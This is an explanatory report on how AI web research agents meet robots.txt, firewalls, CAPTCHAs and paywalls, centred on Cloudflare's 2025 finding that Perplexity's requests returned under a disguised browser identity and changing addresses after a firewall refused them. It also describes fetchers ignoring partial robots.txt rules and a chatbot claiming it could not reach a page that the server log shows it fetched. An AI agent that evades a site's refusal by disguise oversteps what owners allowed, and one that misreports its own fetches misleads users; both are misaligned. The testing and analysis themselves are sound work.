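# AI web research agents that get past CAPTCHAs, paywalls and crawler restrictions

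## How do websites refuse automated visitors, and what kinds of AI software visit them?

AI web research agents are programs that give a language model tools to search the web and open pages, so that it can answer from current sources as well as its training data. Many site owners do not want these agents to visit, or accept them only on certain terms, and have several ways to refuse them. Since 2025, companies and researchers have reported agents obtaining content despite these measures, and some of the disputes have gone to court.

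### From a question to a refusal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a regional newspaper reported about last week's council vote on flood defences. The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. The model picks the two or three results that look most useful and, for each one, produces a short structured instruction containing the address. The developer's software, not the model, then sends the request to the website and adds the returned text to the material the model is working from. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the same sequence of search, selection, fetch and analysis. OpenAI lists three actions for its own search tool: searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page. Its reasoning models can refine their searches as they read, so one question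 may lead to many queries and page requests.

When the newspaper's server refuses the request, the model may receive very little information about why. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, returns a single error code, "url_not_accessible", for HTTP errors in general (HTTP is the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange pages). From that code alone, the model cannot distinguish a publisher's deliberate refusal from a dead link. It can then stop, try another way to reach the article, or answer from the other results and report that one source was inaccessible.

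A workaround is any step that obtains content or access after a site has refused it, whether by the same route or another. The term deliberately covers both disguising a request and reading a licensed copy of the article on a different site, so calling a step a workaround does not imply wrongdoing.

The tool determines how freely a model can choose which pages to open. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in earlier search results, so a model cannot open an archived copy by guessing its address. Anthropic's stated reason for the rule is the risk of data leaks, not publishers' wishes. OpenAI lets developers exclude up to 100 domains from a search or turn off live access. With live access off, the tool uses cached and indexed material, so the newspaper's server receives no new request that it could refuse.

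### The barriers

The mildest barrier is robots.txt, a public text file at the top level of a site in which the owner states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, devised the scheme in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, wrote it up as a formal internet standard in 2022. The newspaper's file might contain these lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
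Disallow: /news/
Allow: /news/weather.html
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler, a program that fetches pages in bulk without any particular user's request. The lines bar GPTBot from the news section but allow it to fetch the weather page. Under the standard, a crawler must look for the group of lines that names it or, if there is none, the group marked with an asterisk, which covers all other crawlers. It then applies the rule that matches the longest part of the page's address, which is why the weather page is allowed. A crawler may also fetch any page that no rule matches. It should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours unless the server is unreachable.

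The standard also covers cases where the crawler cannot get the file. If the server breaks down and returns a status code in the 500s, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. If the file is unavailable and the server returns a code in the 400s, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. A firewall that blocks a crawler from every page also blocks it from robots.txt, so if the firewall answers with a code in the 400s, the standard allows the crawler to fetch anything. Anthropic similarly warns owners that blocking its crawlers' addresses may not give a lasting opt-out, because the crawlers can then no longer read the file.

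These rules are only requests. They "are not a form of access authorization", Koster and colleagues write, and they advise owners who want control to use real authentication. The server doesn't check incoming requests against the file, and crawlers supply their own names, so the file can't stop a program that gives a false name or never reads it. Listing closed paths also reveals them to anyone who opens the file. How far AI companies obey the file is disputed, as is whether it applies when a program fetches a page that a person has just asked for.

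Many site owners still use robots.txt. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 11,100 landing pages. Of the sites, 12.7% named an AI crawler in a Disallow rule, a further 27.2% disallowed all bots, and 24.2% had no robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check a public robots.txt file. Among newspapers, 64% named at least one AI crawler, so the newspaper in the example probably has such a rule.

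A network block is a refusal that the site enforces. The server, or a firewall in front of it, checks each request against a set of rules and rejects those that fail, commonly with status code 403, "forbidden". The rules are usually based on the visitor's behaviour, its IP address or its user agent string, a label that a program sends with each request to identify itself. A program can easily change this label. Addresses are harder to change, but Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, point out that many bots use VPNs, which lend them other addresses, so they can easily replace a blocked one. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, reported that the answer engine Perplexity changed both its user agent string and its network after a block.

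Behaviour looks like a more promising test. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a dummy website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and had seven AI browsing systems and 56 students use it. The systems scrolled in jumps. Some pasted their text whole, and others typed with a few milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the systems from the students, and from one another, almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 out of 1. A classifier that used only technical properties of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, scored 0.82. Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for a large share of websites, sells a bot detector, which detected one of the seven systems in the same study. The study used a single site with three tasks, and developers could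 presumably teach later systems to type more like people.

A website may block automated visitors at the network level even if its owner has never written a rule. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare. It also describes a change the company scheduled for September 15, 2026, which would block training crawlers and agents from pages with advertising on newly added sites unless the owner opted out. Cloudflare has also been testing a variant in which the server answers a crawler with code 402 ("payment required") and a price.

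A CAPTCHA is a test meant to let humans through and stop programs. The site withholds the page, or the next step of a form, until the visitor passes, so this too is enforcement. The oldest familiar form is a puzzle in which the visitor picks out the squares that contain a bus or types some distorted letters. These puzzles test perception, so they work only while software perceives worse than people do. Kim and colleagues cite several studies showing that advances in AI have made them easy to solve.

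Newer tests mostly don't use puzzles. A checkbox test relies less on the tick than on what the service has measured about the browser, and a background test may require no action from the visitor. According to Cloudflare's documentation, its Turnstile service runs small computing tasks in the visitor's browser, checks which functions the browser offers and looks for signs of human behaviour. Site owners can choose a mode that shows a checkbox only when the measurements suggest it is needed, a mode that shows a loading spinner, or an invisible mode. Cloudflare says visitors don't have to decipher images or text. The computing tasks require very little computation from a single visitor but would add up for someone fetching millions of pages. The other checks in effect test whether the visitor resembles an ordinary browser in ordinary use. An AI system that drives an ordinary browser may therefore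 pass without solving anything, so "the agent beat a CAPTCHA" can mean either that it solved a puzzle or that its browser looked ordinary.

Paywalls check whether the reader has paid. A client-side paywall sends the full text to the browser and hides it behind an overlay, and in that respect it is weaker than a plain network block. Some AI systems read a page's underlying structure, as Wang and colleagues explain, while others work from screenshots. A system that reads the structure may receive the hidden text without taking any special step.

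A server-side paywall sends the full text only after the publisher's server has verified the reader's subscription, normally through a login. This is the strongest of the barriers because the full text never reaches a non-subscriber's machine. An agent can still get the article if a copy exists elsewhere or if the agent uses a real subscriber's account. It is debatable whether the second case is a failure of the paywall. Chowdhury holds that an agent fetching for a particular person should inherit that person's subscription.

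### The visitors

Chowdhury cites Cloudflare's figure that programs made 57.5% of the requests for web pages on its network in June 2026, and adds that the figure does not separate AI agents from other programs. Wang and colleagues sort the AI traffic into four types. Where the software runs matters a good deal for the fourth type.

| Visitor | What sets it off | Usual label in the site's log | Whose computer sends the request |
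|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | The developer's own collection of training data | Its own name: GPTBot, ClaudeBot | The developer's |
| Search crawler | The developer's upkeep of a search index | Its own name: OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot | The developer's |
| User-triggered fetcher | A question a user has just asked | Its own name: ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User | The developer's |
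| Browser agent, hosted | A task a user has set | Varies: plain Chrome for ChatGPT agent, its own name for Google-Agent | The developer's |
| Browser agent, local | A task a user has set | An ordinary browser, usually Chrome | The user's |

A site's log records each request's time, source address, page, user agent string and the status code the server returned. Crawlers that identify themselves are easy to find in it. OpenAI publishes the user agent strings and address lists for its training crawler (GPTBot), its search crawler (OAI-SearchBot) and its user-triggered fetcher. It treats the robots.txt settings for the two crawlers as independent, so a newspaper can admit OAI-SearchBot to have its stories appear in ChatGPT's search answers and still refuse GPTBot, which collects content that may be used for training.

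In the example of the flood-defence vote, the most likely visitor is a user-triggered fetcher, a program that fetches a page because a user has just asked something. Kim and colleagues collected logs from 36 of their university's websites in February and March 2025, and found 3,029 visits by ChatGPT-User, a fetcher of this kind, and 1,225 by GPTBot. The newspaper can see from the label which company sent the request, but not who asked or what the question was.

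Browser agents are harder to detect. A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser by reading pages, clicking and typing. At each step, the software sends the browser's current state to the model, the model returns an action such as a click, and the software carries it out. OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome do this on the user's own machine. Their requests come from the user's home or office connection and carry an ordinary browser's user agent string. Wang and colleagues conclude that IP address and user agent string alone cannot distinguish these agents from human visitors. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) points out that browser agents can also reach the saved credentials, email and financial accounts in a user's browser. An agent in a subscriber's logged-in browser looks like the subscriber to the newspaper's server.

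Other browser agents, including ChatGPT agent and Manus, run on remote machines. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison sent ChatGPT agent to a test page and recorded its request (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*). The user agent string was that of Chrome on a Mac, although another line gave the operating system as Linux. A separate, cryptographically signed line contained the name chatgpt.com. A site that checked signatures could therefore recognise the agent with confidence, while a site that read only the user agent string would have mistaken it for a person using a Mac.

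Google-Agent, by contrast, puts its own name in the user agent string and comes from a published range of addresses. PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* (2026) dates it to March 20, 2026. Even a correct name leaves some doubt about whose visit it is. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* points out that remote browsers are used by the customers of these services, and not necessarily by the companies that run them.

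A website's owner can't always tell from a log who or what visited. Of the 761,956 visits in the university data, Kim and colleagues could attribute 317,532 to well-known bots. The rest came from people and from programs that gave a generic or unfamiliar label. Some bots also give the name of a better-behaved bot.

### Who decides on a workaround

Finally, suppose the newspaper refused access but its article still appeared in the chatbot's answer. For every reported case, the question is whether the model chose to continue despite the refusal while it was working, the developer made that choice beforehand, or the user made it.

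The model itself can choose to get around a block. For example, when it fails to fetch an article, it might search for the headline and open a copy on another site without being told to. This is an instrumental step, meaning that the model takes it only because it helps finish the task.

A developer can decide in advance whether its software will obey robots.txt. Google states that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch. A model that relies on such a fetcher gets no signal that a site has objected. This is designed behaviour, meaning conduct that follows from code, settings or policy the developer fixed beforehand. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to having its crawlers and user-triggered fetcher honour robots.txt and not attempt to bypass CAPTCHAs on the sites they crawl. A separate page covers the browsers Anthropic hosts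 for Claude.

The user can also decide that the AI should get past a website's refusal, for example by typing, "This article is behind a paywall. Find me a way to read it." The model may still select the method, within any limits the developer has set.

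## What did Cloudflare find when it tested Perplexity in 2025, and how did Perplexity answer?

On August 4, 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of disguising its software to read websites that had refused it access. As evidence, Cloudflare offered an experiment on a few websites it had set up and an estimate of how much disguised traffic Perplexity was sending across Cloudflare's whole network. In its published reply, Perplexity criticized the estimate but said little about the experiment.

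### The experiment

Corral and colleagues investigated Perplexity for Cloudflare after customers complained that it still had their content despite their efforts to block it. These customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both names its software declares, PerplexityBot (the crawler for its search index) and Perplexity-User (which fetches pages in response to users' requests). They could see their firewalls blocking both. Cloudflare checked the pages concerned and confirmed that the blocks worked.

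The complaints alone proved little, because Perplexity might have indexed a page before the owner blocked it, or found the same text quoted on another site. To rule this out, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that, by its account, nobody could have discovered publicly. Each site's robots.txt disallowed all automated visitors, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, it still gave detailed information about the pages' exact content.

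Cloudflare also saw Perplexity's software make requests under its declared name. When the firewall refused them, requests came from what looked like Chrome on a Mac. Their user agent string gave the version as Chrome 124, by then more than a year old, and contained nothing to connect them with Perplexity. They came from IP addresses outside the ranges Perplexity publishes, and the addresses changed in response to the refusals. Some requests also came through different networks, which Cloudflare saw from changes in the autonomous system number, an identifier for the organisation that runs a large network. A site owner who had blocked every address belonging to one hosting company could therefore still have received the requests.

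Corral and colleagues don't state how many domains they bought or how many questions they asked, and they published no raw logs. A handful of domains is enough to show that the behaviour occurred, though not how often, since the text of an unindexed page on a new site has to come from a visit to that site.

### The traffic estimate

Across its network, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day under the name Perplexity-User. It attributed another 3 to 6 million a day to the undeclared browser. The undeclared requests went to tens of thousands of domains.

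These figures depend on Cloudflare correctly identifying Perplexity's requests on ordinary websites, where a request that appears to come from Chrome on a Mac may come from a person or any number of unrelated programs. The experiment largely avoided this problem because almost the only plausible visitor to a secret test domain was the product that had just been asked about it. To sort the wider traffic, Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to derive a fingerprint, a combination of traits that recurs in requests from the same software. It understandably kept the details private, because a bot's operator could use them to avoid detection, but this means outsiders can't check how many of the 3 to 6 million requests were really Perplexity's.

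### The comparison with ChatGPT

Cloudflare also ran the test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and stopped because the file disallowed it. It stopped again when the team removed that rule and had the server return a block page instead. In both cases, Cloudflare saw no further attempts under other user agent strings.

The ChatGPT test is a useful control because if unrelated programs had been finding the new domains by chance, some would presumably have turned up during it. The result also shows that an AI product can comply when a site refuses it access and still function, at least on a test this small.

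The conditions may not have been identical, though. By Cloudflare's description, ChatGPT encountered the robots.txt rule and the block page one at a time, whereas Perplexity encountered them together. Corral and colleagues criticise Perplexity for sometimes not fetching robots.txt, but they don't say whether their firewall rules also covered that file. If the rules did, Perplexity's declared crawlers could not have read it, and the robots.txt standard may then have allowed them to treat the site as open. That would excuse ignoring robots.txt, but it would not explain why a browser with no declared link to Perplexity visited the site after the firewall had blocked Perplexity by name.

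The comparison also describes ChatGPT as it was in August 2025. The marketing agency Seer Interactive reports in *Do LLMs Respect robots.txt?* that OpenAI removed wording about ChatGPT-User's compliance from its documentation in December 2025.

### What stopped the undeclared browser

Cloudflare's bot detector scored all of the undeclared traffic as automated. The undeclared browser also failed Cloudflare's managed challenges, in which Cloudflare chooses a check that the visitor must pass before the site serves the page. On this evidence, Perplexity got past the firewall rules of the customers who complained, which blocked it under two names, but it did not get past the managed challenges. Customers who already challenged suspected bots were therefore protected from the undeclared browser too.

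When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared browser, Perplexity still produced answers from other sources, including other websites, but they were vaguer and lacked the details of the original pages. Corral and colleagues read this as a sign that the block had worked. It is also some of the best evidence they have that the disguised browser was supplying Perplexity with content, since the details would be unlikely to disappear when the browser was blocked if it belonged to somebody else.

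Other websites have little information about a brand-new test domain. But a newspaper's competitors have often covered the same event, so Perplexity could give a good answer about it without opening the newspaper's page. Using a competitor's own reporting is not a workaround, because it does not involve obtaining the content that the newspaper refused to provide.

### The delisting

Cloudflare responded by removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It also added the undeclared browser's signature to a blocking rule that all its customers could use, including those on free plans.

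Cloudflare verifies bots to assure site owners that they identify themselves honestly and behave acceptably. Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, as updated in July 2026, requires a bot to identify itself by a reliable method, such as a cryptographic signature or a published address list, obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable request rate and have no record of evading owners' preferences. Cloudflare's default settings had historically exempted verified bots from bot blocking, so delisting could cost Perplexity access even to sites whose owners didn't object to it. Search Engine Journal advised owners who wanted Perplexity's visits to check their Cloudflare settings.

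Losing this status can reduce a company's access to websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that between a fifth and a quarter of sites refuse an AI agent that declares itself but cannot prove its identity, while admitting Anthropic's verified fetcher. A few intermediaries are responsible for most of this difference in treatment. An unverified company loses access when its agent identifies itself, which gives it a reason to send an ordinary browser instead. Revoking verification to punish disguise may therefore encourage more of it, unless the company expects to regain its status by behaving well.

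Perplexity may since have regained its verified status. In April 2026, Cloudflare's *Bot reference* listed both PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, and directed readers to a public directory for an up-to-date list of verified bots. That directory had an entry for Perplexity-User in June. But the entry does not give the fetcher's verification status, and Cloudflare's *BotBase* documentation from July describes the directory as covering every bot the company tracks, so the entry is weak evidence that Perplexity was verified again. The entry also gives the location of public keys that a site can use to check whether a signed request comes from Perplexity-User. This would help a site owner recognise the declared fetcher, but would not expose an undeclared one.

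### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity's spokesman, Dwyer, first said the bot was not Perplexity's, according to *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of evading anti-bot rules* (Gülen, 2025). Perplexity then posted a fuller reply on X, titled *Agents or Bots?*. Its tone is angry and much of it concerns Cloudflare's competence, but it also includes several factual claims.

Perplexity's most important claim was that Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic. It wrote that the 3 to 6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers running in the cloud, and were unrelated to Perplexity. It acknowledged using BrowserBase occasionally for "highly specialized tasks", at fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If Perplexity's figures are right, that is at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to it.

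Such a mistake is plausible. TollBit, a company that tracks AI traffic to publishers, lists Browserbase among the services that provide remote browsers for AI developers' agents. It describes visits from these services as indistinguishable from ordinary human traffic. The browsers typically identify themselves as standard Chromium, the open-source software on which Chrome is built. A fingerprint that recognised Browserbase's browsers could easily count all its customers' visits together. Without Cloudflare's fingerprint or Browserbase's records, an outsider can't tell which company's count is closer to the truth.

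Misattribution is a poor explanation of the experiment, however. BrowserBase's other customers had no evident reason to visit Cloudflare's secret domains, and their visits would not have put the contents into Perplexity's answers. *Agents or Bots?* does not explain how the contents got there. The experiment also did not require millions of requests, since a small share of the 45,000 that Perplexity acknowledged would have been enough to visit a few test sites.

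Perplexity's admission offers a possible explanation for what Cloudflare found, since Perplexity was paying for a service whose browsers resemble the one Cloudflare saw. Perplexity did not specify the "highly specialized tasks". They might have included opening pages that Perplexity-User had been blocked from, though neither company has shown this. If so, the requests were Perplexity's for a site owner's purposes, even though another company's machines sent them.

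Perplexity also objected to the word "crawling". It wrote that its agents fetch a page only when a person asks for something, and that the 20 to 25 million declared requests were of this kind. This is a fair description of the experiment, in which Cloudflare's staff typed questions and the visits followed. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that Perplexity was secretly collecting pages in bulk, and calling the undeclared browser a "stealth crawler" goes beyond what the tests can show. Perplexity also argued that a user's request exempts a fetcher from robots.txt. Even if it does, the test sites also had a firewall block, and Perplexity already had a fetcher that identified itself when answering users' questions. Perplexity gave no reason for sending a browser under another name once a site had refused that fetcher.

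Perplexity also claimed that its user-driven agents neither store what they fetch nor use it for training. Cloudflare's experiment provides almost no evidence about this, because a detailed answer shows that software read the page but not what happened to the text afterwards. Cloudflare could have tested for storage by deleting the pages and asking the same questions again, but it reports no such step. The claim also covers only the user-driven agents, not PerplexityBot, which exists to build a search index. Perplexity later responded to a lawsuit from Reddit by stating that it had never trained AI models on content at all, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*.

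Finally, Perplexity questioned Cloudflare's methods and motives. It said Cloudflare had obscured its methodology, declined to answer questions and published a diagram of Perplexity's workflow that did not resemble the real system. One explanation it offered was that Cloudflare wanted publicity and that Perplexity, itself a Cloudflare customer, was a useful name for getting it. Cloudflare did have a commercial interest in the issue. Storyboard18's *Cloudflare accuses AI startup Perplexity of bypassing anti-scraping rules* (2025) noted that Cloudflare had recently launched a marketplace where site owners could charge AI scrapers, and Cloudflare's post about Perplexity recommends the company's own bot protection.

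This interest is a good reason to be cautious about the traffic estimate, which depends on a proprietary method. It is a weaker reason to doubt the experiment, which anyone with a new domain and a firewall could have repeated. Repeating it now would be less informative, because Corral and colleagues predicted that the behaviour would almost certainly change once they had published. If a new test did not find the behaviour, that would not show that they had been wrong.

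### The reports from 2024

The developer Robb Knight described this pattern before Cloudflare did. In June 2024, he set his server to block AI bots, published a post about how he had done it, and asked Perplexity what the post was about. Gruber (2024) quotes Knight as saying he got a perfect summary, with details that Perplexity "couldn't have just guessed". The request for the post appeared to come from Chrome on Windows 10. It did not include Perplexity's user agent string, and its IP address seemed to be outside Perplexity's published ranges.

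The technology magazine WIRED investigated the same conduct that month. *Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine* (2024) reported that an IP address missing from Perplexity's public list of crawler addresses had visited websites owned by WIRED's parent company, Condé Nast, at least 822 times in three months. Perplexity removed the link to that list from its documentation that week. MacStories, a website about Apple products, also found that Perplexity had accessed its server without the declared user agent string.

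These reports bear on the argument about BrowserBase because Knight asked about one page on his own server and could look at the visit that followed, so he didn't need a fingerprint to sort millions of requests. He also had no bot-blocking service to sell. WIRED's publisher did have an interest in how AI companies use its articles, but WIRED's evidence agrees with Knight's. Cloudflare described a Mac browser and changing IP addresses, while Knight saw Windows and WIRED found a single unlisted address. The cases may therefore involve different systems, but they make it harder to attribute the 2025 result to an error in Cloudflare's measurements.

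In an undated help page, Perplexity acknowledges that users could previously ask for a summary of a specific address even if robots.txt blocked it, which it compares to users copying and pasting the text themselves. It says it has disabled this feature to prevent misuse. The explanation covers the disregard of robots.txt but not the browser disguise. It is also unclear whether Perplexity disabled the feature before or after Cloudflare's test. If it did so before August 2025, the change did not prevent the detailed answers about Cloudflare's domains, but if it did so afterwards, its conduct may have changed since the test.

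### Later tests

The clearest later evidence comes from Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, an undated article online by July 2026. The testers pasted the secret addresses of two pages on a small website into each of twelve AI assistants by hand, asking for a summary and the unique reference number on each page. Robots.txt allowed one page and disallowed the other. An assistant that returned the correct number must have obtained the page, and the server log recorded what had visited each page.

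Perplexity, ChatGPT and Claude did not fetch the disallowed page, but the other nine assistants did. Perplexity fetched the allowed page under the name Perplexity-User, from an IP address that the testers could verify against the company's published ranges. The log showed no disguised visit to the disallowed page, which would have stood out because nobody else knew the secret URLs.

This contrasts with 2025, but the test was easier. The site disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt but did not block it with a firewall. Cloudflare had seen the disguised browser appear when a firewall refused the declared crawler. Search Engine World also ran only one round on one site. The result suggests that Perplexity was obeying robots.txt by then, at least for pages a user named directly, but it can't show whether Perplexity had stopped switching to an undeclared browser when blocked.

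In the same test, the server's log showed that Perplexity's fetcher had successfully obtained a page, but the chatbot told the tester that it could not access it. (The article also states that every fetched page's reference number came back correctly, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Perplexity had ended its reply to Cloudflare by suggesting that anyone who wanted to understand its systems should "just ask", but this result suggests that a chatbot's account of its own fetches is less reliable than the server's log.

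Reddit set another trap, but its findings remain allegations in a lawsuit. According to an October 2025 report in The Decoder, Reddit created a post that only Google's crawler could reach and says its contents appeared in Perplexity's results within hours. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) attributes this to scraping of Google's results pages, which is different from visiting Reddit itself in disguise.

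### Who chose to send the browser?

Cloudflare's experiment gives good evidence that a refusal led to a second, disguised attempt, but much less evidence of what happened inside Perplexity between the two. The company's fetching software may have had a fixed rule to retry through a remote browser whenever a site refused Perplexity-User, which would be designed behaviour. Alternatively, the model may have had access to both a fetcher and a browser, and selected the browser after the fetcher failed in order to answer the question. That would be an instrumental step, though Perplexity had made it possible by supplying the browser. An outside supplier might also have handled the retry. The website would have received much the same requests in each case.

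The user is the least likely source of the decision to get past a block. Cloudflare's staff, who were the users in this test, asked Perplexity about the domains, and nothing in their account suggests that they asked it to bypass any restrictions.

If Cloudflare's estimate is even roughly right, Perplexity's fallback ran millions of times a day across tens of thousands of sites, which suggests a programmed retry rather than separate decisions by a model. This is only weak evidence, because a model with the same tools and instructions might also make the same choice millions of times. ChatGPT's better conduct doesn't settle the matter either, because its model may have chosen to respect the refusal or may have had no second tool to try.

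The most direct evidence is on Perplexity's help page, where the company describes summarising blocked pages as a "feature" that it later disabled. That earlier disregard of robots.txt was therefore part of the product, not something a model improvised. Perplexity also says it relies on third-party crawlers to help build its search index, and has updated its agreements so that these suppliers respect robots.txt too. Neither statement shows what sent the disguised browser to Cloudflare's domains. To find out, an investigator would need Perplexity's internal record of the tool calls and retries that followed each question.

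## Do AI companies obey robots.txt when a user has asked the question?

Perplexity argued in its reply to Cloudflare that a user's request exempts a fetcher from robots.txt. OpenAI and Google now take a similar view of their own fetchers, while Anthropic says its fetcher obeys the file. The fetchers' actual behavior is harder to establish, because the controlled tests are small and the largest dataset belongs to a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

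### The companies' policies

OpenAI tells site owners that they can use robots.txt to manage GPTBot, its training crawler, and OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler. But it says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for users, because users initiate those visits. OpenAI doesn't explain when the rules do apply. Disallowing OAI-SearchBot doesn't stop ChatGPT-User from opening a page.

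OpenAI adopted this wording on December 9, 2025. PPC Land, which credits the marketing consultant Pieter Serraris with spotting the change, reports that the old page applied "the following robots.txt tags" to all three bots, while the new one mentions only the tags for OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. PPC Land concluded that ChatGPT-User would now ignore the file, which is more definite than anything OpenAI wrote. Before the change, OpenAI explicitly told site owners they could opt out of ChatGPT-User through robots.txt, according to *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* by Cui, Zha and colleagues.

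Perplexity says that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt because a user has asked for the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. But Perplexity's undated help page on robots.txt opens by saying that the company "respects robots.txt directives", which is consistent with the first statement only if it refers to PerplexityBot, its search crawler. Even when robots.txt disallows PerplexityBot, Perplexity may still index a page's headline and a brief factual summary.

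Anthropic clarified in February 2026 that all three of its bots follow robots.txt, including Claude-User. Disallowing Claude-User prevents Anthropic's system from "retrieving your content in response to a user query", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*. Anthropic warns site owners that this may make their sites less visible to Claude's users.

Google exempted user-triggered fetchers from robots.txt before it had AI agents. According to PPC Land, Google divides its software into three groups. Common crawlers such as Googlebot always obey robots.txt when they crawl automatically, special-case crawlers such as AdsBot may or may not, depending on product agreements, and user-triggered fetchers ignore it. An older version of Google's documentation contains the same exemption and illustrates it with two narrow uses, RSS feeds and Site Verifier, which checks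 a token on a site at a user's request. Google's current list also includes the NotebookLM fetcher, which opens pages that users have added as sources, and Google-Agent, a browser agent that can find its own way around the web.

### What the fetchers did in controlled tests

Kim and colleagues ran the most systematic test in early 2025, on one of their university's busier websites. They used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The ordinary version, which served as a baseline, disallowed only three minor paths. In the second, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests. The third allowed bots into only one section of the site, and the fourth disallowed everything. At the university's request, eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two versions.

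Each bot received a compliance score between 0 and 1 under each rule. For the total ban, the score is the share of the bot's requests that were for robots.txt itself, which a bot may always read. A bot that makes two requests for robots.txt and eight for articles scores 0.2. When the rule leaves one section open, requests for pages in that section also count as compliant, so the same bot would score 0.5 if three of the eight articles were in that section. For the delay, the score is the share of gaps between a visitor's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Requests at 0, 10, 50 and 95 seconds leave gaps of 10, 40 and 45 seconds, two of which are long enough, so the score is 0.67.

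| Bot | Type | 30-second delay | One section open | Everything disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | User-triggered fetcher | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | Training crawler | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PerplexityBot | Search crawler | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the bot was following the rule. Kim and colleagues counted a visitor that made only one request as having respected the delay, and a fetcher that opens single pages for different users will often do that. ChatGPT-User in fact scored slightly higher on this measure before the site asked for a delay. ClaudeBot's 0.480 was also about the same as its baseline, so there is no sign that it slowed down on request, although Anthropic now tells site owners that it supports the delay rule. (That rule is a common addition to robots.txt, not part of the formal standard.)

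ChatGPT-User, the only one of the three that fetches pages specifically for users, apparently obeyed a rule that closed the whole site but ignored one that closed most of it. Under the total ban, it requested only robots.txt, a change from the baseline far too large to be chance. When the site left one section open, its score was statistically no different from its score before the restriction. OpenAI's training crawler showed the same pattern more mildly, scoring 0.305 and 1.000.

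Cui and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-User ignored a partial restriction. They set up a web server whose robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except one directory, and on March 28, 2025, they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. The server's log recorded ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and then the forbidden page within the same second. At the time, OpenAI was still telling site owners that they could use robots.txt to block ChatGPT-User. The speed suggests that code handled the file, rather than the model reading the rule and deciding to break it.

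When Cloudflare tested ChatGPT that August on sites that disallowed everything, ChatGPT-User stopped crawling. All three 2025 results would make sense if OpenAI's software handled total bans correctly and narrower rules badly, though nobody has shown that this was the cause. If it was, OpenAI may have since fixed the problem, because in Search Engine World's later test ChatGPT did not fetch a disallowed page on an otherwise accessible site, even though OpenAI's policy might have allowed it to.

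Cui and colleagues also asked ChatGPT 20 questions about current prices and rankings on each of five sites that barred ChatGPT-User. Its answers were exactly right between 36% and 60% of the time, depending on the site, and the researchers took this as proof that ChatGPT had accessed the sites. Correct answers are weaker evidence than a server log, because a correct price could have come from a search index or another shop.

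PerplexityBot did the reverse of ChatGPT-User. It mostly kept to the open section, but under the total ban its score of 0.202 was no better than its baseline. This appears to conflict with Perplexity's promise that PerplexityBot obeys robots.txt. However, some of those visits may have been for users. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that PerplexityBot appears to both build an index and fetch pages in response to live questions. A site owner can't allow one and refuse the other if both arrive under the same name.

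The experiment covered one university website, and each rule was in force for only two weeks. A bot using an old copy of robots.txt could have broken a new rule it had not yet read. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread the file within a week. Kim and colleagues also looked for impostors using a known bot's name by checking for requests from unexpected networks. They found possible impostor requests for 18 bots, usually fewer than five each, so impostors probably account for few of the violations.

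### TollBit's figures

TollBit has published figures on robots.txt since late 2024, based on AI bot traffic to the publishers in its network. The figures don't all measure the same thing. TollBit also sells those publishers a paywall that charges bots for access, and they have more reason to buy it if they think robots.txt doesn't work.

| Period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.3% | Share of AI bots' requests |
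| March 2025 | Over 26 million | Number of requests |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% | Share of AI bots' requests |
| Second half of 2025 | About 30% | Share of AI bots' requests |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% | Share of page-fetching bots, European sites |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly half | Share of European sites naming ChatGPT-User in a Disallow rule |

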